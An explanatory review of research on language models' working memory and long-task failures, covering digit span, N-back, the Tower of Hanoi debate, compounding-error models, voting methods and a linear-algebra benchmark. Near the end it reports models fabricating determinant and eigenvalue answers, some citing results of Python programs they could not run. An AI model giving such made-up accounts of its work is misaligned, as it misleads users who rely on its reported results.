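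Language models do much better on tests of simple storage. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that six models could repeat 50 digits in order almost perfectly, while people can repeat about seven. When the models had to repeat 15 digits in reverse order, accuracy ranged from 0% for Qwen2-7B to 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models. The digits are equally available in both versions, so the difficulty must come from having to reverse them.

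People and models can both fall for lures and still differ in their other errors. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models and compared them with published human results. At 2-back, both people and models answered "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matches. But the models gave false alarms on 33% of ordinary non-matches, compared with 7% for people and 4% for Gong's models. Gong had given each model solved examples and its own threshold, which may account for much of the difference between the two sets of models. Hou and colleagues conclude that a shared lure effect doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

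Only three of their models separated matches from lures better than people did, and all three wrote out their reasoning before answering. Writing it out would let a model list the letters and count back. In Wang and Sun's task, however, written reasoning didn't generally help, and some models used up their output limit before finishing.

Newer models may no longer fail at the levels that prompted this research. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored near-perfectly on ten memory tasks, among them 1-back to 3-back and reversed digits. Some had only about 8 billion weights, so size alone can't explain the difference from earlier results, and the prompts may matter a great deal.

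Wang and colleagues also gave models a real storage limit, letting them keep only four short notes and making them answer from those alone. The models' digit spans became much more like people's, but their mistakes didn't. The models often left off the end of the sequence, so after one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 94% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

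## When a language model knows the algorithm but cannot finish it

A long task can defeat a system that gets almost every step right. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and the system never goes back to correct a mistake. It then completes *t* steps without an error with probability

*p*^*t*

At 99% per step, this falls to one half after 69 steps.

Researchers have debated such failures mostly using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves.

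| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a solver makes each move correctly 99% of the time, its success rate on the Tower of Hanoi drops from 73% with five disks to almost zero with nine, even though its algorithm and error rate per move stay the same. A sudden collapse in success is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm is wrong.

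Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a system can complete with probability *s*:

length = ln *s* / ln *p*

If *s* is one half, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the length from 69 steps to 693. A model can therefore become able to complete tasks ten times as long through an improvement that barely changes its score on a test of single steps.

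### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They focused on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all now several generations old. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, that drop began at seven or eight disks.

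Two other findings are harder to explain by rare slips alone. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but they began to write less as they neared the collapse, even though most of their token allowance was unused. Putting a complete algorithm in the prompt also didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble both finding solutions and carrying out logical steps.

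If the models already knew the algorithm, which appears in many programming textbooks, we wouldn't expect them to gain much from seeing it again. To answer this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers have to swap ends along a line. Supplying an algorithm made no real difference there either. But that algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search. A procedure that gives the next move directly would have been a better test of execution.

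Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. In someone else's replication, a model stopped listing moves and wrote that it was keeping the answer from getting too long. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those versions, along with all Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

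The token limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were stopping early. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models' answers contained wrong moves, and that with eight disks the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is a good reply, because a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

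Early errors are much weaker evidence against slips. If a model made each move correctly 98.5% of the time, half of its attempts would contain an error by move 46, and only 2% would reach the end of an eight-disk puzzle without one.

Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling one at random. It then failed completely at the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved 18% of the time with random sampling. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause of failure, though a network's internal calculations can be imprecise without it. Repeated attempts at the same prompt are also nearly identical at temperature zero, so they amount to little more than one trial per puzzle.

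A constant slip rate explains the results on larger puzzles less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for 10 disks, so if the model was following it, it failed on moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. With a constant slip rate, the first error should come at about the same point in both. Some of the difference may be chance, but together with the shorter reasoning it suggests that the model worked differently on the larger puzzle.

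The models' failures in River Crossing are also difficult to explain as slips. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and the models often went wrong by the fourth. A solver that usually makes dozens of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi should nearly always make 11 here if it slips at the same rate. The models probably lacked a good way to find the moves, or misunderstood the rule about who can be together.

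### Writing a program and following it

Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and others did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen didn't run enough trials to measure the accuracy precisely.

The programs show that the models could state a correct algorithm, but not that they could follow it. A student might recite the instructions for long multiplication and still forget to add the carries. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may be able to reproduce the program without being able to work through it. A computer running the program keeps track of the disks and the unfinished moves, which the model may be unable to do reliably.

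Sinha and colleagues use different evidence to argue that the models knew what to do. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, which is more convincing because they were applying the algorithm. However, the first 31 moves of any larger puzzle shift the top five disks to another peg, and the models solved five-disk puzzles almost perfectly, perhaps partly from memory. Forty correct moves may therefore be weaker evidence that a model knows the algorithm than they seem.

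### Solving the puzzle in stages

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached in the previous one. In 10 attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so the length of a single answer wasn't the main problem.

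Asking for the moves in stages separates the effect of a long answer from that of a long task. But the model still has 255 chances to slip, and nothing in the procedure corrects errors from earlier stages. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues took the result as evidence of a weakness in reasoning about complex puzzles, but the experiment can't show whether the model slipped or used a wrong algorithm.

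When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, and had little difficulty with boats for two. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

Another experiment removed the need to keep track of the disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make their moves through a program that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position after each move. The models began failing on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often looped through the same positions.

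If the models had known the right algorithm and only lost track of the disks, seeing the position should have helped. It seems more likely that they lacked a reliable method for choosing the next move from an arbitrary position. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once. The prompt also contained every earlier move, and a long record of back-and-forth moves may have led the models to make more of them.

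### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues tried to settle the matter by separating planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "chair" is 17 and "river" is −40, the correct totals after those two words are 17 and −23. The prompt contained all the information the model needed, and each word determined the next step.

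All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

Sinha and colleagues found that the models' accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

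To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen proportion of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a longer text does some harm in itself. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. The errors didn't make the text longer, so length can't explain this additional loss. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect on turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse when those answers contained errors.

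Hu and Lewis found the same kind of drift in the N-back task. The drift is better described as interference. It isn't a shortage of memory, and it isn't a bug in how the model adds, since the same weights add correctly after a record with no mistakes. One could also argue that the model is correctly following a different rule, because training taught it to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

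Reasoning models mostly didn't show this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the prompt were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in its prompt. Or the models may not have used the earlier answers, since their reasoning didn't refer back to them. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped models that don't reason, which fits the second explanation.

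Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Written steps give a transformer more room for sequential computation, and without them even very large models managed no more than about six words. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If their errors were independent, these results would mean one error in about 540 steps for Gemini and one in about 9,800 for GPT-5. The scores date from 2025 and don't indicate the limits of current models, but they show how much models can differ on a task that requires no planning.

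### Errors that build up

Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that *p*^*t* is too simple, and *A model of errors in transformers* proposes a replacement. In this account, attention gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens. The resulting errors add up along the text, and the language model gives a wrong answer once their total crosses a threshold. Because a repetitive task contains many similar tokens, the errors tend to push in the same direction, and their typical size grows in proportion to the number of steps, *c*.

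The formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: the noise level *r* and the number of different ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such ways, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp( −1 / (*r* × *c*²) )

The table compares this formula, with *r* set at 0.0001, to independent slips at a rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent slips | Errors that build up |
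|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When errors build up, a model is almost perfect on short tasks and then gets worse quickly, so the collapse looks even more sudden.

One of the paper's tests used a Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, labelled at random so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution. The prompt also explained how to choose which disk to move by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the models had to write more moves, and the formula fitted the decline. Across the paper's eight tasks, the assumption that errors are independent did not fit the results well.

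This supports the view that the models had a usable algorithm but executed it imprecisely. The evidence for noise in attention is less direct, because it comes from the shape of the accuracy curves rather than measurements inside the models. Accuracy might also fall this way if early mistakes made later ones more likely, as in the running totals.

The paper also reports that a different prompt reduced errors in multiplication. It told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, such as 4*x* + 7 for 47, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. The labels may have helped attention find the right digits, but the prompt also changed the procedure, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

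### A million moves by voting

Voting tests more directly whether errors are random. If a model is usually right and its errors vary between attempts, asking for the same step several times and taking the most common answer should remove most of them. If the model makes the same error every time, the most common answer will still be wrong.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request for every move, giving the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asking for the next move and the resulting position. With an even number of disks, a solver needs no other information. One well-known method moves the smallest disk every second turn, always in the same direction round the pegs, and in between makes the only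 legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The program accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the chance of completing *s* steps without an error is

( 1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k* )^(−*s*)

Without voting, a model that gets 99% of steps right has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini, the model used, made errors on fewer than 1% of steps, so a lead of three was enough.

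The errors were mostly random. When Meyerson and colleagues tried the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. In the full run, however, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding badly formatted and very long answers, which were more likely to be wrong, removed some of these repeated errors.

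A small model that doesn't reason could therefore carry out the individual steps of a puzzle far larger than those that reasoning models had failed to solve. But the prompt supplied the algorithm, and a separate program stored the position and determined when to call the model for the next move, so the model and program produced the perfect solution together. This resembles Warren's idea of building up addition from single steps, with the advantage that something outside the model carries each step's result to the next.

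Su and colleagues had also asked for one move at a time, and their models got worse. But their procedure kept the whole history in the prompt and had no voting, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. The amount of work in each vote also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote on the total of many additions only slightly increased the length of task a model could complete. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost of their method grows exponentially with the number of steps in each vote, because completely correct answers become rare.

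### Steps that voting cannot repair

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried single steps and voting on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, with the strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never rose above 8% on any step, which is low enough for voting to work. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were easy, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time.

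Some steps were hard for GPT-5.2 too. The table shows how often it solved the whole puzzle with one answer per step, with voting, and with a method called lookahead.

| Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per step | Voting | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

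Independent errors at a constant rate cannot explain the voting results, because the model solved 96% of the 288-move puzzles but none of the 255-move ones.

The errors usually came from writing out the new board, which the model had to do at each step, rather than from choosing the move. On the hardest steps, o4-mini tended to omit one red checker from a long row of red checkers, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. When Pushkin and Abbé told o4-mini which move to make and asked only for the new board, it did about as badly as when it also had to choose the move. The hard steps also differed considerably between models, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the puzzle itself.

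When the model's first answers disagree, lookahead has it write the next eight moves instead of one. The model does this from both the current position and the previous one, and the program takes a vote on the results for the disputed step. On the hardest step of the puzzle with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. The weights were the same in each case, so the model could produce the right board, but whether it did depended on where it started. Lookahead used about 7.8 million tokens per solution with 15 checkers, compared with 1.4 million for voting. According to Pushkin and Abbé, more votes wouldn't have helped, because they would have kept agreeing on the same wrong board.

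Voting can distinguish random errors from repeated ones, but a repeated error may still come from failed execution, as when an adder overflows. Losing count in a long row of identical symbols looks like a similar limit, on how precisely the model can track its position. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering each checker, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but they haven't tested this. If numbering made the hard steps disappear, it would mean the models' method for making moves was already right.

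### Inferring a memory limit from wrong answers

Some newer studies attribute failures on long tasks to limited working memory without testing memory separately. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. It describes a sharp collapse once a solution is too long for the model's "state-tracking capacity". Small errors that compound over many steps would produce the same collapse in a model with no such limit.

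In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) gave 10 models problems about square matrices (grids of numbers) and didn't let them use a calculator or run code. One task was to find the determinant, a single number calculated by multiplying entries and adding or subtracting the products. Nine models were perfect or nearly perfect on 3×3 matrices. On 5×5 matrices, four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, got at least 74% right, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large got between 36% and 54%, and the other four got between 0% and 12%.

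The models that failed could still describe the method correctly, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they lacked working memory, not knowledge. But a larger grid also takes far more work, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The full expansion of a determinant has 6 products for three rows, 24 for four and 120 for five. If a model got each product wrong 1% of the time, its accuracy would fall from 94% to 79% and then to 30%, even with unlimited memory. Agarwal and colleagues report that making models use more efficient methods didn't restore their accuracy, which counts against this explanation. However, efficient methods such as row reduction often introduce fractions, which make the arithmetic harder.

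The kind of error also changed with grid size. On the smallest grids, sign errors caused a third of all wrong answers, and 17% were fabrications. On the largest, 47% were fabrications, some of which cited the results of Python programs that the models could not run. Calculation slips don't explain why a model would stop calculating and make up an answer.

However, about two-thirds of the fabrications on the largest grids came from questions that asked for the grid's eigenvalues. To find these, a model has to work out a determinant that contains an unknown and then solve the resulting equation. With five rows, the equation involves a fifth power, and no general formula using ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve such equations. The models needed an approximation method that small grids didn't require, so these questions changed the algorithm as well as the amount of work. Some models may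 have given up on a method that was too long, like the children who switched to an easier way of subtracting partway through VanLehn's tests.

"Working memory" is also an odd name for the limit, because a model may have a number available and still fail to use it, as in the N-back task. A better test would keep the amount of arithmetic the same and vary how many unfinished results the model must return to. If accuracy fell only when there were more unfinished results, a limit on keeping track of them would be a good explanation. Researchers could look inside the model to see whether it had lost the earlier results or picked out the wrong ones.
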